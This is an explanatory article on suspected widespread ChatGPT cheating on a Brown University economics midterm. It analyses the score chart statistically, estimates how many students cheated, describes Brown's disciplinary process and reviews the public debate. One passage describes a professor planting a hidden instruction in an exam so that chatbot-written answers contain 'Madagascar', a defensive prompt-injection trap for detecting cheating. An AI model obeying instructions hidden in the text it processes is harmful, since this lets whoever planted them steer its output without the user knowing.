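Students with very high scores sometimes do worse the next time just because of regression to the mean. An exam score depends partly on what a student knows and partly on luck, such as which questions come up. Many of the students with the highest scores were lucky that day. Their luck won't reliably repeat, so as a group they will do worse on the next exam even if they know as much as before. For the same reason, the student with the lowest score should expect to gain a few points, so the rise from 55 to 59 means little by itself.

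Regression to the mean cannot lower the average of a whole class by much, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. If luck typically moves one student's score by 10 points in either direction, it moves the average of 86 students by about one point. The 59 students who took the final had done slightly worse on the midterm than those who left, so they were not selected for high midterm scores.

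The same idea, applied to classes rather than students, could explain some drop from the average of 96, but not a drop to 48.6. An average of 96 was extreme for ECON 1170, so the class's next result should have been closer to the usual one. No earlier class had averaged under 65 on either exam, so a return to normal would have left this class well above 48.6.

Another odd feature of the chart is that students' scores on the two exams don't seem to be correlated, as Why Evolution Is True remarks. An anonymous reader of the blog reported no correlation for the full class, and a correlation of 0.38 after dropping two low scores and every 100. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all.) This feature is easier to misread than the last one, because both exams were supposed to measure knowledge of the same subject, so a lack of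 correlation can look like further evidence of cheating.

A ceiling effect would weaken the correlation in an honest class too. Suppose two students work alone at home, and one understands the course much better. With unlimited time, both solve every problem, but the better student loses two points for a careless mistake. That student scores lower on the midterm but will probably score higher on the final.

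This can happen to a whole class when its scores are close together. Suppose differences in knowledge alone would give the midterm scores a standard deviation of three points, and random slips alone would give them a standard deviation of four. The correlation between the midterm and a perfect measure of knowledge would then be only 0.6 (3 / √(3² + 4²)). The correlation with a real final, which measures knowledge imperfectly, would be lower still.

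The missing correlation doesn't help much in deciding whether students cheated, because it could have come from an honest class taking a very easy midterm or from a class in which most people copied their answers. The size of the fall in scores is far more informative.

### A harder exam and a time limit

The final may have been harder than the midterm, or broader, since finals often cover a whole semester. The top scorer lost only half a point, which is some evidence against this, because even the best students would probably lose some points on such an exam. But one student's score can't rule out a harder exam, since someone who really understands the material can easily answer a question that most of the class gets wrong.

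Earlier finals are better evidence. They were just as broad if they covered the same course. No class had averaged under 65 on one. Serrano would have had to write a much harder final than usual to cause the drop, and he had already made the midterm harder than usual.

A suspicious student might reply that Serrano had told the class he expected a low result and had some interest in being right. He may have lowered the pass mark because the class was weak, or because he realized he had set too hard an exam. A colleague could settle this fairly easily by comparing this year's final with a few old ones.

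The time limit surely lowered students' scores, but students in earlier years also had time limits, and their averages were never this low. If students in ECON 1170 usually do about as well on finals as on midterms, the time limit could explain a fall from 96 to somewhere between 65 and 80, which leaves at least 16 points of the drop unexplained.

The time limit explains the rest of the drop only if students could have averaged 96 honestly at home. It could have made honest students do worse in May, but it doesn't show that students earned their March scores honestly.

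### Weaker students, or the loss of the best ones

If the students the take-home format attracted were less prepared than the 30 or fewer Serrano usually taught, scores on the final should have been low even without cheating. The scores should also fall into two groups, one close to those of earlier classes and one much lower.

The 59 students earned about 2,867 points in total. If 30 of them were typical ECON 1170 students and averaged 65, as the weakest earlier class had, they would have earned 1,950 points. That would leave about 917 points for the 29 students in the second group, or about 32 each.

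The result depends on the assumptions. If the 30 typical students had averaged 75, the others would have averaged 21. If only 20 of the 59 were typical and they averaged 65, the other 39 would have averaged 40, the lowered pass mark.

A weak class is the best innocent explanation for the final taken by itself. A course that triples in size because of its exam format may well attract many students who can't do the work. But the same students had taken the midterm, where nearly everybody on the chart scored 85 or more. If the newcomers were so weak, it is hard to see how they wrote almost flawless proofs in March.

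The opposite explanation is that the best students left. The 27 students who left had done better on the midterm than those who stayed, so their departure could have lowered the average on the final even if nobody had cheated.

If all 27 students who left had taken the final and scored 100, the class average would have been (59 × 48.6 + 27 × 100) ÷ 86, or 64.7. That is just under the previous minimum of 65, which may have been rounded. But the assumption is very generous, because nobody who took the final scored 100. If those 27 had averaged 65 instead, the class average would have been 53.7.

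### Fear of the classroom

Serrano told Pascual that many students still felt anxious on campus because of the shooting. Some must have found it hard to concentrate during the final, which may have lowered their scores.

Distress of this kind should affect people very unevenly. Some would hardly notice it, while others might be unable to write anything. To bring even the weakest earlier class down from 65 to 48.6, it would have had to lower scores by about 16 points on average. If it affected one student in three, each of those students would have had to lose about 50 points.

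The students most afraid of being in a classroom were also the most likely to have left before the final, so their scores aren't in the average. Students at Brown also had other in-person exams that May. If distress had such a large effect, averages should have fallen sharply in many courses, especially in large introductory economics classes like the one whose study session the gunman attacked. Gioino and Pascual report no such drop, although neither seems to have looked for one. Brown could check this from its own records.

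These explanations could all be true at once. A class with many weak students, some of them frightened, could well average under 50 on a timed exam, particularly if the exam was a little harder than usual, so 48.6 is probably a believable average for an honest class. But the midterm needs explaining too, and being weak or frightened doesn't help students write proofs. Explaining both exams without cheating means relying almost entirely on the midterm's unlimited time, which would have had to raise a weak class's average from about 49 to about 95 on unusually hard questions. It would also mean that so many students gave the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT by coincidence.

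### Help that didn't come from AI

Students could also have broken the rules without a chatbot, by working together or looking things up. This would produce the same pattern as cheating with AI, so the chart can't be used to distinguish between the two. Scores would be high at home and low in the classroom, and they would drop the most for students who had contributed least to the shared answers.

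The answers are better evidence than the average of where students got their proofs, because a correct proof counts the same toward the average whatever its source. The convoluted proof suggests that students used ChatGPT, and the identical exams Serrano found suggest that they collaborated, possibly by sharing a chatbot's answer. Both probably happened.

Unsupervised exams worried professors before ChatGPT. PZ Myers writes on Pharyngula that he assumed his students were cheating when their scores rose during the pandemic. He doesn't say how much the scores rose, and the students may have had other reasons for doing better at home.

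Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn had better data for their paper *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (2023). In spring 2020, the pandemic forced courses at Iowa State University to move their exams online mid-semester, so the same students took supervised exams first and unsupervised ones later. Across 18 courses and about 2,000 students, the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.59, meaning that students who had done well in the classroom mostly did well at home too.

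A correlation like that doesn't show that students were honest. If every student gains 10 points by looking at their notes, the average rises but their ranking stays the same. So Myers could be right about his own classes without contradicting Chan and Ahn. Their study does show that, in 2020, an unsupervised exam could still give a professor a good deal of information about who had learned the material.

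Serrano could learn almost nothing of the kind from the midterm in ECON 1170. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his midterm had a strong ceiling effect and the Iowa State figure comes from many courses of different types. But AI could plausibly make scores less informative. In 2020, students who cheated on an unfamiliar proof could find only patchy help, and it worked better for those who already knew the subject. A chatbot that can write the whole proof helps the weakest students the most and brings everybody to about the same score.

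### How many students cheated

Serrano has what Pascual calls "conclusive evidence" that at least 50 students (58% of the class) cheated on the midterm. Pascual doesn't explain where the number comes from, but one can test it against the average.

If a share *p* of the class cheated and all scored 100, while the honest students averaged *h*, the class average is 100*p* + *h*(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 96 gives *p* = (96 − *h*) ÷ (100 − *h*). This estimate depends on how well honest students would have done at home, which nobody knows. For *h*, 72.5 is the middle of the 65 to 80 range that Serrano gives for past midterms, 80 is the top of that range, and 90 allows for a large benefit from unlimited time.

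But only 40 students scored 100, so if more than 40 cheated, some of them must have lost points. The last column of the table therefore uses an assumed average of 98 for cheaters, which was the median midterm score according to The Brown Daily Herald.

| Average of honest students | Cheaters, if they averaged 100 | Cheaters, if they averaged 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 72.5 | 85% (about 73 students) | 92% (about 79) |
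| 80 | 80% (about 69) | 89% (about 76) |
| 90 | 60% (about 52) | 75% (about 65) |

Serrano's estimate of "at least 50" is cautious by this measure, because it is slightly below the smallest number in the table. A count of 50 would be right if cheaters scored 100 and honest students averaged a little over 90. That average would be higher than any earlier class's, even though this exam was harder.

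The higher estimates also have a problem. If honest students had averaged 72.5 and cheaters 100, there would have been about 13 honest students, most of them scoring in the 60s, 70s and low 80s. The chart has very few midterm scores that low. So either almost everybody cheated, or the honest students did much better at home than earlier classes had in person. The second seems more likely, since some students presumably followed the rules and unlimited time must have helped them.

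That favors the bottom row, but the estimate depends heavily on the average assumed for honest students. If honest students averaged 92 and cheaters 100, half of the class cheated. If honest students averaged 94, only a third did. The midterm average alone therefore can't prove that a majority cheated, but the final makes such high averages for honest students harder to believe. For most of the class to be honest, dozens of students would have had to score in the 90s on the midterm without help, and only one student in the room did so on the final in May.

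The calculation also counts anyone whose score came from forbidden help, whether from a chatbot, a friend or a textbook. It treats cheating as all or nothing, even though a student who broke the rules by asking ChatGPT about one problem, after solving the other four alone, gained much less than one who copied everything.

In November 2026, The Korea Daily reported that 53 of the 86 students, or 62% of the class, had admitted to using AI. That count is close to the figure of "at least 50" and could make such estimates unnecessary. Serrano had first voided the midterm so that nobody would get a zero for telling the truth. He also increased the weight of the final and had students write an essay on the role of a university education.

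If the report is accurate, the 53 confessions are better evidence than any calculation from averages, and 53 is probably a minimum, since some cheaters would have kept quiet even without a penalty. But Gioino and Pascual both interviewed Serrano in June, after he had voided the midterm, and neither mentions a confession. The confessions may have come later, but by then many of the 86 were no longer his students. If none of the students who left confessed, 53 of the 59 who took the final must have done so.

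Other details in the article also conflict with earlier accounts. It says that Brown recommended remote exams because of the shooting, whereas Serrano told Pascual that the idea was his. It also says there was no formal investigation because concrete evidence was lacking, although 53 confessions would have been concrete evidence. The number fits the scores well, but Serrano or a second reporter needs to confirm it.

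### Why the scores convict nobody

A large fall in score is not necessarily a sign of cheating, because an honest student should also have done worse in May, with three hours instead of unlimited time. A student who scored 92 at home and 68 in the classroom would have fallen by 24 points, even though 68 was a respectable final score by the standards of earlier years. TechSpot treats any large fall as a sign of cheating, so it goes too far in concluding from the chart that only two students probably took the exams without AI.

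The Korea Daily lists a similar test among Serrano's recommendations for other professors, which is to treat a gap of 20 points or more as a red flag. Such a gap may be a good reason to talk to a student, but it would be very weak proof of cheating, because the typical honest student in a course like this one could easily have a gap close to 20 points.

A stricter limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 59 students had cheated on the midterm, and that 25 of them dropped more than 30 points on the final. Suppose 6 of the 29 honest students also dropped that much, because they panicked, worked slowly or had studied the wrong topics. A professor who accused everyone with a drop that large would accuse 31 students. About one in five would be innocent, and the professor couldn't tell from the scores which ones.

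Even the three students' drops from 100 to 0 are ambiguous. If these students handed in blank exams, their zeros don't show how much they knew. One may have relied on ChatGPT in March and seen no point in attempting the May final without it. Another may have been unable to stay in a classroom for an exam five months after the shooting.

A small gap between midterm and final scores doesn't prove innocence either. The top scorer clearly knew the material by May and is an unlikely suspect, but a student could have used AI on the midterm out of nervousness and then learned everything for the final. The student who scored 55 and then 59 has the best claim to have worked alone, mostly because cheating with a good chatbot would probably have produced a score higher than 55.

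Serrano told both Gioino and Pascual that the empirical evidence of fraud was "overwhelming". That is a fair description of the evidence about the class as a whole. The same 59 people scored about 46 points lower on average on the final than on the midterm, no earlier final had gone so badly, and the explanations that don't involve cheating make one exam's scores easier to understand but the other's harder. To accuse a particular student, he would need evidence from that student's own midterm, such as an answer that matched another exam word for word or a proof that the student couldn't explain.

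## The dispute over how Brown should investigate

Brown's Academic Code Committee, the elected, faculty-led body that judges alleged cheating, wants Serrano to submit a separate complaint and a copy of the exam for each student he suspects. Serrano says administrators mostly didn't respond to him until he went to the press. Brown says he hasn't given the committee what it needs.

### What Serrano sent, and when Brown answered

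Serrano told Gioino that he first sent his evidence to the dean of the college and to the provost, Brown's chief academic officer. Neither replied at first. Pascual reports that the president and the dean didn't reply, and doesn't mention the provost, so Serrano may have written to all three. Neither article dates the messages, but Gioino places them after the final, so Serrano would have written in May and waited a few weeks at most before he went to the committee.

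Serrano sent the committee the scores from both exams in May and heard nothing back, according to the Inside Higher Ed article that Why Evolution Is True reprints. After turning to the committee, however, he received a note calling the incident "a wake-up call". Pascual's wording suggests that the dean sent it, but Gioino doesn't name a sender.

The Brown Daily Herald reported the suspected cheating in April 2026. Serrano's complaint about the administration became public in June, when El País published Pascual's article on June 28 and Fortune published Gioino's a day later. Serrano told Inside Higher Ed that after the June articles, the committee asked him, through his department chair, for individual complaints with copies of the exams.

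API Evangelist (2026) writes that Serrano got a response only after he went public. That seems true of the committee but not of the whole administration, since he had already told Pascual about the note. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026) reports that Serrano said Brown would have done nothing if he had kept quiet. The timing fits his suspicion, but the committee may just have been slow at the end of the academic year.

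### What each side says

Serrano called the administrators' response "meek". In a GoLocalProv interview quoted by Legal Insurrection, he said the cheating was terrible but he was in some sense "more disappointed by the reaction of the university". He called the case a "systemic failure" that Brown's leaders had to address. On July 12 he repeated his criticism in an op-ed for The Free Press, which Fox News summarized.

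He also told Pascual that students "always get the benefit of the doubt" because Brown gets generous donations from very wealthy families whose children often study there. He said he had seen this on other occasions, but Pascual's article gives no examples. The request for individual evidence is weak support for his suspicion, because Brown's rules had required such evidence for years.

Brown's spokesman, Brian Clark, told Inside Higher Ed that the procedure is the same for one student or several. He said "multiple academic leaders" had contacted Serrano to explain how the committee could formally take up his allegations, and that Serrano had not yet provided the necessary details.

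Clark gave no dates, so the two accounts could both be true if the academic leaders explained the procedure only after the June articles. If they had explained it in May, Serrano's complaint would be much weaker. The emails would settle the question, but neither side has published them. Clark's statement also doesn't explain why the committee didn't answer in May, as Why Evolution Is True points out.

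Serrano and Brown also seem to want different things. Serrano had told students that he wouldn't fail them for cheating, and he had already dealt with the grades by voiding the midterm. In his interview with Pascual, he asked Brown to publicly admit how serious the situation was and open a broad debate, so that professors would not have to fight alone. Brown offered him a way to bring charges against individuals, but a hearing on whether one student cheated can't produce the public statement he wanted.

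### How an Academic Code case works

The text of Brown University's *The Academic Code* (2022) dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, and doesn't mention AI, but its rules still cover Serrano's midterm. Students must answer exam questions from their own memory and ability, "without any assistance whatsoever" unless the instructor allows it, and unauthorized help on a take-home exam counts as cheating.

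The closed-book rule makes ECON 1170 an easier case than many others because it gave students a stated standard for AI use. In an interview Brown University (2026) published on August 20, Michael Littman, the associate provost for AI, said it is "really difficult" to hold students to a standard for AI use that nobody has stated.

The code and The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025), an article on how the process works in practice, describe these steps:

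1. A professor files an allegation, which Brown University now accepts through an online form. For an exam, the professor has to supply a copy, give specific grounds for the charge and explain how they discovered the problem.
2. Love Wallace, the associate dean responsible for the code, reviews the allegation. She considers whether the behavior would be a violation if it happened, then informs the student and offers a meeting. She may withdraw the allegation after hearing the student's side.
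3. A student with no earlier violations can accept responsibility without a hearing. The professor then chooses a penalty, from a warning to no credit for the course, and the student completes a project to reflect on what happened.
4. In other cases that warrant a hearing, a panel of three decides. It consists of a dean other than the one who screened the case and, normally, two professors from an elected pool of six. The student can dispute the evidence, call witnesses and decline to answer questions, but can't bring a lawyer.
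5. The panel asks whether it is "more likely than not" that the student broke the code. Lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. It is much lower than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials.
6. A student whom the panel finds responsible has five working days to appeal to the dean of the college. The dean normally considers only new information or a serious procedural error.

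The possible penalties are a reprimand, loss of credit for the exam or assignment, no credit for the course, suspension, dismissal with a chance to return, expulsion, and revocation of a degree. For most offenses the minimum is loss of credit for the work. Because Serrano had already voided the midterm, that penalty would not lower anyone's grade. But Brown would normally notify the student's parents and keep a permanent internal record, and the student would have to report the penalty when applying to graduate, law or medical school. A mistaken finding could therefore do a student a lot of harm even with the usual minimum penalty.

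A student who drops the course can still face a case, because the code covers everyone enrolled at Brown. It also covers graduates in matters involving their academic records.

The committee's request for one complaint per student follows naturally from the code, which does not explicitly require separate complaints but describes every step for a single accused person with rights of their own. Brown is right that a set of scores does not meet the requirements for an exam case, because it includes neither the exams nor the grounds for each charge. But the code also urges professors to report their suspicions, and the dean who screens a case is supposed to consult the faculty involved, so somebody could have told Serrano in May what was missing.

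The dean of the college had one good reason to say little. The dean decides appeals and appoints the person who screens cases, so commenting publicly on whether the class had cheated could have made a later appeal look unfair. The dean could still have sent Serrano a link to the form.

The code also urges professors to avoid situations that make unauthorized help easy to get, and an unsupervised closed-book exam in 2026 was such a situation. Serrano had a humane reason for choosing the format, and a poor choice of exam doesn't excuse cheating on it.

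### Fifty complaints at once

Between 100 and 145 students go through the process in a typical academic year, Wallace told The Brown Daily Herald in 2025. Complaints against the 50 or more students Serrano suspects would add at least a third to that number, and perhaps half. Serrano had not asked to bring these charges, and if each took an hour to write up, they would take him more than a week of full-time work.

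Brown's economics department had dealt with group cheating before. In spring 2023, Alex Poterack, who was teaching intermediate microeconomics, saw students talking and looking at each other's papers during a crowded final and filmed them on his phone. Afterwards he emailed the class that anyone who came forward would get no credit for the course but face no further consequences, and that he would report the others he had caught.

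Many students confessed, including some whom Poterack had not caught, while others who appeared on the video did not. He reported those students to Wallace.

Poterack had direct evidence of what particular students did, which Serrano lacks. But students Poterack had no evidence against also responded to his offer, probably because they didn't know what the video showed. Serrano's students don't know which exams his graders matched with ChatGPT's answers either, so a similar offer might have worked in March. However, private settlements make it harder for Brown to identify repeat offenders, which is one reason professors are supposed to refer all suspected cases under the code.

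The Korea Daily later reported that 53 students had admitted using AI. If that is correct, the admissions would be far stronger evidence for complaints than the scores. But if Serrano used the admissions to seek penalties, he would punish the students who had been honest with him and spare those who had kept quiet.

### Why strong evidence against a class can be weak against a student

If exactly 50 of the 86 students cheated, which is Serrano's minimum, any student picked at random is more likely than not to have cheated, and that meets the committee's standard of proof. A panel that relied on this figure alone could find all 86 responsible, including 36 who were innocent.

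Legal theorists call this problem the gatecrasher paradox. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet most people would think it wrong for the organizer to win a lawsuit against every one of them. That probability is the same for every spectator, so someone who paid but kept no ticket couldn't rebut it. An honest student in ECON 1170 would be in the same position if the panel looked only at the class's scores.

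The convoluted proof is better evidence because only some students' exams contain it. In the earlier illustration, about three of the 33 students who used it were honest, so each of the 33 would be about 91% likely to have copied it. That is far above the "more likely than not" standard, so a panel that relied on this proof alone would probably find all 33 responsible.

A second match would reduce that risk. If one honest student in 20 would come up with the unusual proof, and one in 20 would write some other passage that resembles ChatGPT's answer, only one in 400 would do both by chance, assuming the two are unrelated. A student who likes proofs by contradiction might use them on several questions, so the second match should ideally be of a different kind, such as an uncommon term that the course never used. Neither Gioino nor Pascual says how many exams had more than one match.

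Asking students to explain their own proofs would also produce evidence about each student. A student who can't say why a step is necessary, or what a term means, probably didn't write the proof. The questions have to come soon after the exam, though, because with time an honest student may forget a proof and a dishonest one may learn it. The committee made its request almost four months after the exam.

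Drafts can help an accused student. Wallace told The Brown Daily Herald that in AI cases the committee looks mainly for "evidence verifying a student's writing, rather than verifying generative AI". This could mean notes, early versions and a file's editing history for an essay, while for a proof it would be scratch paper with false starts. Most honest students should have produced such scratch paper on a hard exam with unlimited time, but students had little reason to keep it after March, so one who has none isn't necessarily guilty. Jonathan Pober, a physicist and former committee member, told the newspaper that the committee had no standardized method for AI cases.

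Editing histories are also becoming less reliable. *Student Cheating Is Becoming Impossible to Detect in an A.I. Era* (highplainsdem, 2026), a forum post, excerpts a New York Times article on "humanizers" and "autotypers", which students learn about on TikTok and YouTube. Humanizers reword AI text to read more like a person's. Autotypers enter text into a document gradually, as if someone were typing it.

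Some professors set a trap for AI use before the exam. Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University in Mississippi hid an instruction in a midterm, and 32 of his 35 students turned in answers containing the out-of-place word "Madagascar", according to OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026). An honest student would have no reason to write that word, so each exam containing it is strong evidence against the student who submitted it. One flaw is that software that reads a page aloud to a blind student may also read out the hidden instruction. The method also can't help a professor who becomes suspicious only while grading.

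### Detection software and the Texas case

AI-detection software may be unreliable, though it seems simpler because a professor can run every exam through it in minutes. In 2023 a team at Temple University tested the detector from Turnitin, a company best known for finding plagiarism. Team member Stephanie Laggini Fiore told Gecker (2023), in *College professors are in 'full-on crisis mode'*, that the detector was "incredibly inaccurate". It was best at confirming that a person had written a text, less dependable at recognizing a chatbot's work, and worst with mixtures of the two.

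Chatbots and detectors have both changed since then, so the Temple result is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's detectors. Humanizers have also made AI text harder to detect. Brown's AI committee concluded in July 2026 that nobody can check with complete accuracy whether a student has used generative AI, and advised professors to put less emphasis on punishment.

Even a very good detector would be risky to use on a whole class. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of honest exams, there would still be about a 30% chance that it flagged at least one of 36 honest students. Proofs are also unusually hard to judge by their style, because they are short and full of symbols and stock phrases.

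The best-known false accusation of a whole class relied on an even weaker method. In 2023 Jared Mumm, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted his students' final papers into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It said yes, and he gave everyone in the class an incomplete, according to Gizmodo's *A Professor Flunks an Entire Class, Saying All the Students Used ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people, so its answers were worthless as evidence. Gecker reports that the university later cleared most of the class.

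Serrano's graders used a sounder method, because another expert could repeat their comparison and judge how close the matches are. The Texas case is still a good reason for Brown to insist on individual evidence, because Mumm was also convinced he had caught everybody.

### How Dartmouth handled a similar case

A graduate program at Dartmouth College took a gentler approach after a take-home final in public health. Craig Westling and Manish Mishra, who helped lead the program, describe the case in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for EDUCAUSE, an association that promotes technology in higher education. Thirteen of 40 students had submitted answers with similar paragraph structures, the same unusual vocabulary and the same material from outside the course. When the teaching team tried an AI search engine, its answers had all of these features too.

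Students had three days to complete the open-book exam. They could study with AI beforehand but not use it during the exam. The program withheld the grades and listed innocent explanations before anyone spoke to the students. The director of student affairs then interviewed all 13 students separately over five days and told each that the interview was not an accusation.

Several students said they had used AI only to prepare for the exam. One had put every question from a teaching assistant's study guide into a chatbot. If others did the same and shared the results, they could all have learned the same phrases without breaking a rule. A professor who had gone straight to formal charges might never have heard this explanation.

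The interviews were much worse at finding out whether anyone had cheated. The director told students that the program trusted them and that there were plausible innocent explanations, so a student who had cheated only had to agree with one of them. One student said they could have used AI in a way nobody would ever detect. Westling and Mishra report more trust and better rules afterwards, but they don't report any test of whether the students' explanations were true.

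The innocent explanation is also less convincing for ECON 1170. Serrano's exam was closed-book, so students could not copy from a study guide, and they were unlikely to have memorized the answer to a question he had just written.

In the spring, Brown could have combined interviews like these with an oral test on each student's own proofs. Only students who couldn't explain their work and whose exams matched ChatGPT's answers or a classmate's would have faced a complaint. At Dartmouth's pace, interviewing all 86 students would have taken about a month.

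### Where the case stands

In mid-July 2026 Svrluga reported that Brown was "looking into" what had happened in Serrano's class. She didn't say whether this meant a formal case, and Clark had said about a week earlier that Serrano had not provided the details for one.

The August 20 interview is the latest dated account of the committee's work. Littman said the committee "continues to do its work" on the reports it receives, and that Brown's AI committee wanted it to consider written AI rules when judging those reports. The provost, Francis J. Doyle III, said professors had to share the responsibility by rethinking how they test students. Neither mentioned ECON 1170, or any hearing or penalty.

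## The public argument over "becoming idiots"

Brown's code deals with individual violations, but Serrano told reporters that students who let AI do their work also make themselves irrelevant, lower the value of their degrees and push society into decline. Some readers agreed, while others blamed the exam, the university or the pressure on students.

### How the story spread

In April, The Brown Daily Herald covered the case as campus news about exam formats and interviewed Serrano's colleagues, including Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, who doubted that any professor could still have "any confidence in a take-home exam". On April 28, the UCLA Faculty Association's blog, *Straws in the Wind* (2026), reprinted part of the Herald's article, so some professors elsewhere knew about the case two months before the international press did.

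Pascual's El País article of June 28 turned the case into a dispute between a professor and his university. It added the estimate of at least 50 cheaters, Serrano's complaint about Brown and the story of his blindness. The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon shared the story in *AI cheating on math econ at Brown* (2026). Pascual called the case the biggest known scandal in the Ivy League, which is wrong if it means cheating of any kind, because Harvard investigated about 125 students in 2012 over a take-home exam in a government course. On June 29, Gioino claimed only that it was the largest known scandal involving AI, which is easier to defend. Her Fortune article also added Serrano's speech to the class and his remark about idiots.

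Inside Higher Ed published Whitford's *Cheating with AI* (2026) on July 8, with Brown's reply and a chart of each student's two scores. The chart made the story easy to share. Aftermath, which mostly covers video games, ran *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart* the same day, and technology sites such as TechSpot and The Decoder soon followed. These later articles mostly repeated Inside Higher Ed's reporting, and nearly all the figures came from Serrano, so the additional coverage doesn't strengthen the evidence.

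On July 13 Fox News shifted the focus to Brown's response, the subject of Serrano's op-ed the day before. A few days later, Svrluga's article in The Washington Post added examples from other universities and described new devices for cheating, such as eyeglasses with a built-in camera and AI. She also reported that hundreds of people had contacted Serrano since the El País article, most of them confirming that worry about AI in the classroom is widespread. Their responses are weak evidence of how common cheating is, because people who share Serrano's worry are more likely to contact him.

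### The remark and the speech to the class

Serrano made the remark about idiots in two interviews. He told Gioino that if workers just press a button and let an AI agent do their work, the result is "a world in which humanity has chosen to become idiots". "We stop thinking," he added. To Inside Higher Ed he said, "We cannot choose to become idiots." Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, quotes the sentences before that remark, in which he warned that society can't accept many of its "best young minds" thinking that cheating is OK.

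Fortune's version of Serrano's remark is a conditional prediction about work, while Inside Higher Ed's is an appeal, mainly about honesty. Fortune's headline dropped the condition and left only "Humanity has chosen to become idiots", which sounds as though Serrano thought it had already happened. The Next Web used the appeal in its headline, "We cannot choose to become idiots".

Serrano had been blunter with his own students. When he returned to class after the midterm, Gioino reports, he told them that anyone who had just pressed a button was "completely irrelevant". He asked why they were at a university if they refused to learn and work hard, and whether they thought they needed a Brown degree to press a button. He ended by reminding them that they had all signed the honor code and said, "Sadly, that's the value of your signature."

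Svrluga places the question "Why are you here?" after the final, when Serrano told the class that he was voiding the midterm. He may have asked it twice. Gioino's timing for the speech is more likely, because a class doesn't normally meet after its final exam. If so, honest students heard the rebuke while most of the cheaters, as Serrano suspected, were absent.

The speech was about effort as much as honesty. Serrano told Svrluga that losing his sight had taught him that "learning and succeeding doesn't come without effort". He isn't against technology that makes work easier, though. Pascual mentions that technical progress has recently made it easier for Serrano to write papers and prepare exercises.

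### Whether the button-presser adds anything

Serrano's claim that such a student is irrelevant follows from economists' view that employers pay for what a worker adds. If a chatbot gives the same answer whoever asks, the person asking adds almost nothing, and the employer can hire someone cheaper to ask or automate the request.

The economist David Friedman, in *AI and Exams*, asks why an employer should want to know how students do without a tool they will have at work. A basketball coach, he writes, doesn't test players with one hand tied behind their back. He compares AI to the calculator. If everybody who does arithmetic has a calculator, arithmetic by hand may no longer be worth testing, and the same could be true of proofs that AI can write. He thinks it was Serrano's job to find ways to test the skills that AI can't replace.

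One of Friedman's readers replied that university exams use problems somebody has already solved, while employers pay people to solve new ones. The reader argued that a graduate who never learned the basics can't give an AI good instructions or judge its output. Similarly, the reader said, calculators save time for people who understand arithmetic but don't help anyone else understand it.

A calculator also does much less of a student's work than AI does. A commenter on Why Evolution Is True remembered a 1974 chemistry course that allowed only slide rules, though students could use calculators by the next semester. He wrote that AI is harder to accommodate because it produces the whole derivation as well as the answer. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas one who used a good chatbot on the ECON 1170 midterm may not have had to decide anything.

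The midterm scores give Serrano's claim some support. The student who did best on the final had scored about 95 on the March midterm, below 40 classmates, 22 of whom never took the final. If AI wrote most of the perfect midterms, knowing the subject added little to what AI could do on those questions. A harder exam might have shown a difference, because scores on this one were capped at 100.

But the same result supports Friedman. If a chatbot can do the proofs reliably, a graduate who can do them by hand doesn't add much on that task either. Serrano also has to show that learning to write proofs makes people better at work that AI can't do for them. That is plausible, and most teachers believe it, but neither of his exams tested it. To test it, he would have had to give students a new problem and a chatbot, then see whether those who had learned the material did better.

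Friedman himself defends exams without AI on different grounds, arguing that they may be useful to employers because they show how well a person can learn, whatever the subject. Few graduates will need Arrow's theorem at work, but someone who has mastered it can probably master other difficult things. A student who has a chatbot do the exam hides that information. This is a better answer to the calculator comparison than a claim that proofs are useful.

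### What a degree tells an employer

Serrano also warned that cheating would eventually devalue the degree. When Gioino asked him about the case, he brought up a New York Times essay about Stanford students who treated an elite university as a place to collect a credential, and called their reasoning "very naive". "The Brown label is Brown for a while," he said, but if the university keeps producing mediocre students who refuse to learn, employers will sooner or later find out.

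Economists call this kind of credential a signal, following a theory Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. Employers can't directly see how able applicants are, so they look for something that able people can get more easily than others. A difficult degree works as a signal even if students never use what they learned, as long as weaker students find it too hard to be worth the effort.

Suppose an able worker is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and a weaker one $60,000. If only able people earn the degree, employers can afford to pay graduates $100,000. If chatbots let weaker students earn it too, and they make up half of all graduates, the average graduate is worth $80,000. Employers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than that. An able student who never cheated then loses $20,000 a year because of those who did. (These figures are only an illustration.)

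This makes cheating harmful to other students, but not naive. One more cheater hardly changes what employers think of Brown, while that student gets the full benefit of the higher grade. Somebody who finds a good job before employers catch on has already benefited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody cheated, yet each student gains by cheating whatever the others do. Serrano's argument is therefore a strong reason for Brown to prevent cheating, but a selfish student would have very little reason to stop because of it.

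The scores show that one grade in one course had stopped being a useful signal, but not that employers have noticed or would think less of Brown if they did. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the hiring and pay of Brown graduates for years. The name may also hold its value for a while because Brown is hard to get into. It accepts only about 5.5% of applicants, according to Calcalist, and employers may be impressed that somebody got in at all.

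The damage is also reversible. After the supervised final, a passing grade in ECON 1170 was informative again, because 19 students had failed. A degree would lose its value as Serrano fears only if many courses kept relying on work that AI can do.

### Whether students think cheating is acceptable

If many of the most able young people think cheating is OK, Serrano told Inside Higher Ed, that leads to "a declining society, to a failed society". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, fully agrees with him.

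The exam results are poor evidence for this claim about students' beliefs, because people often do things they think are wrong. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, the philosopher Victor Kumar (2026) describes very different reactions from students he confronted about AI-written work. Some expressed remorse, which he admits they may have faked, and one begged for the harshest punishment. Several denied the accusation. One sent him a chatbot conversation as proof of innocence, but the log showed that it had started after Kumar raised the matter.

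ECON 1170 was also an unusual class, because the promise of take-home exams may have attracted more students who were willing to cheat. Even if most of the class cheated, the share of all Brown students who cheat could be much lower, and larger studies are a better guide to that share.

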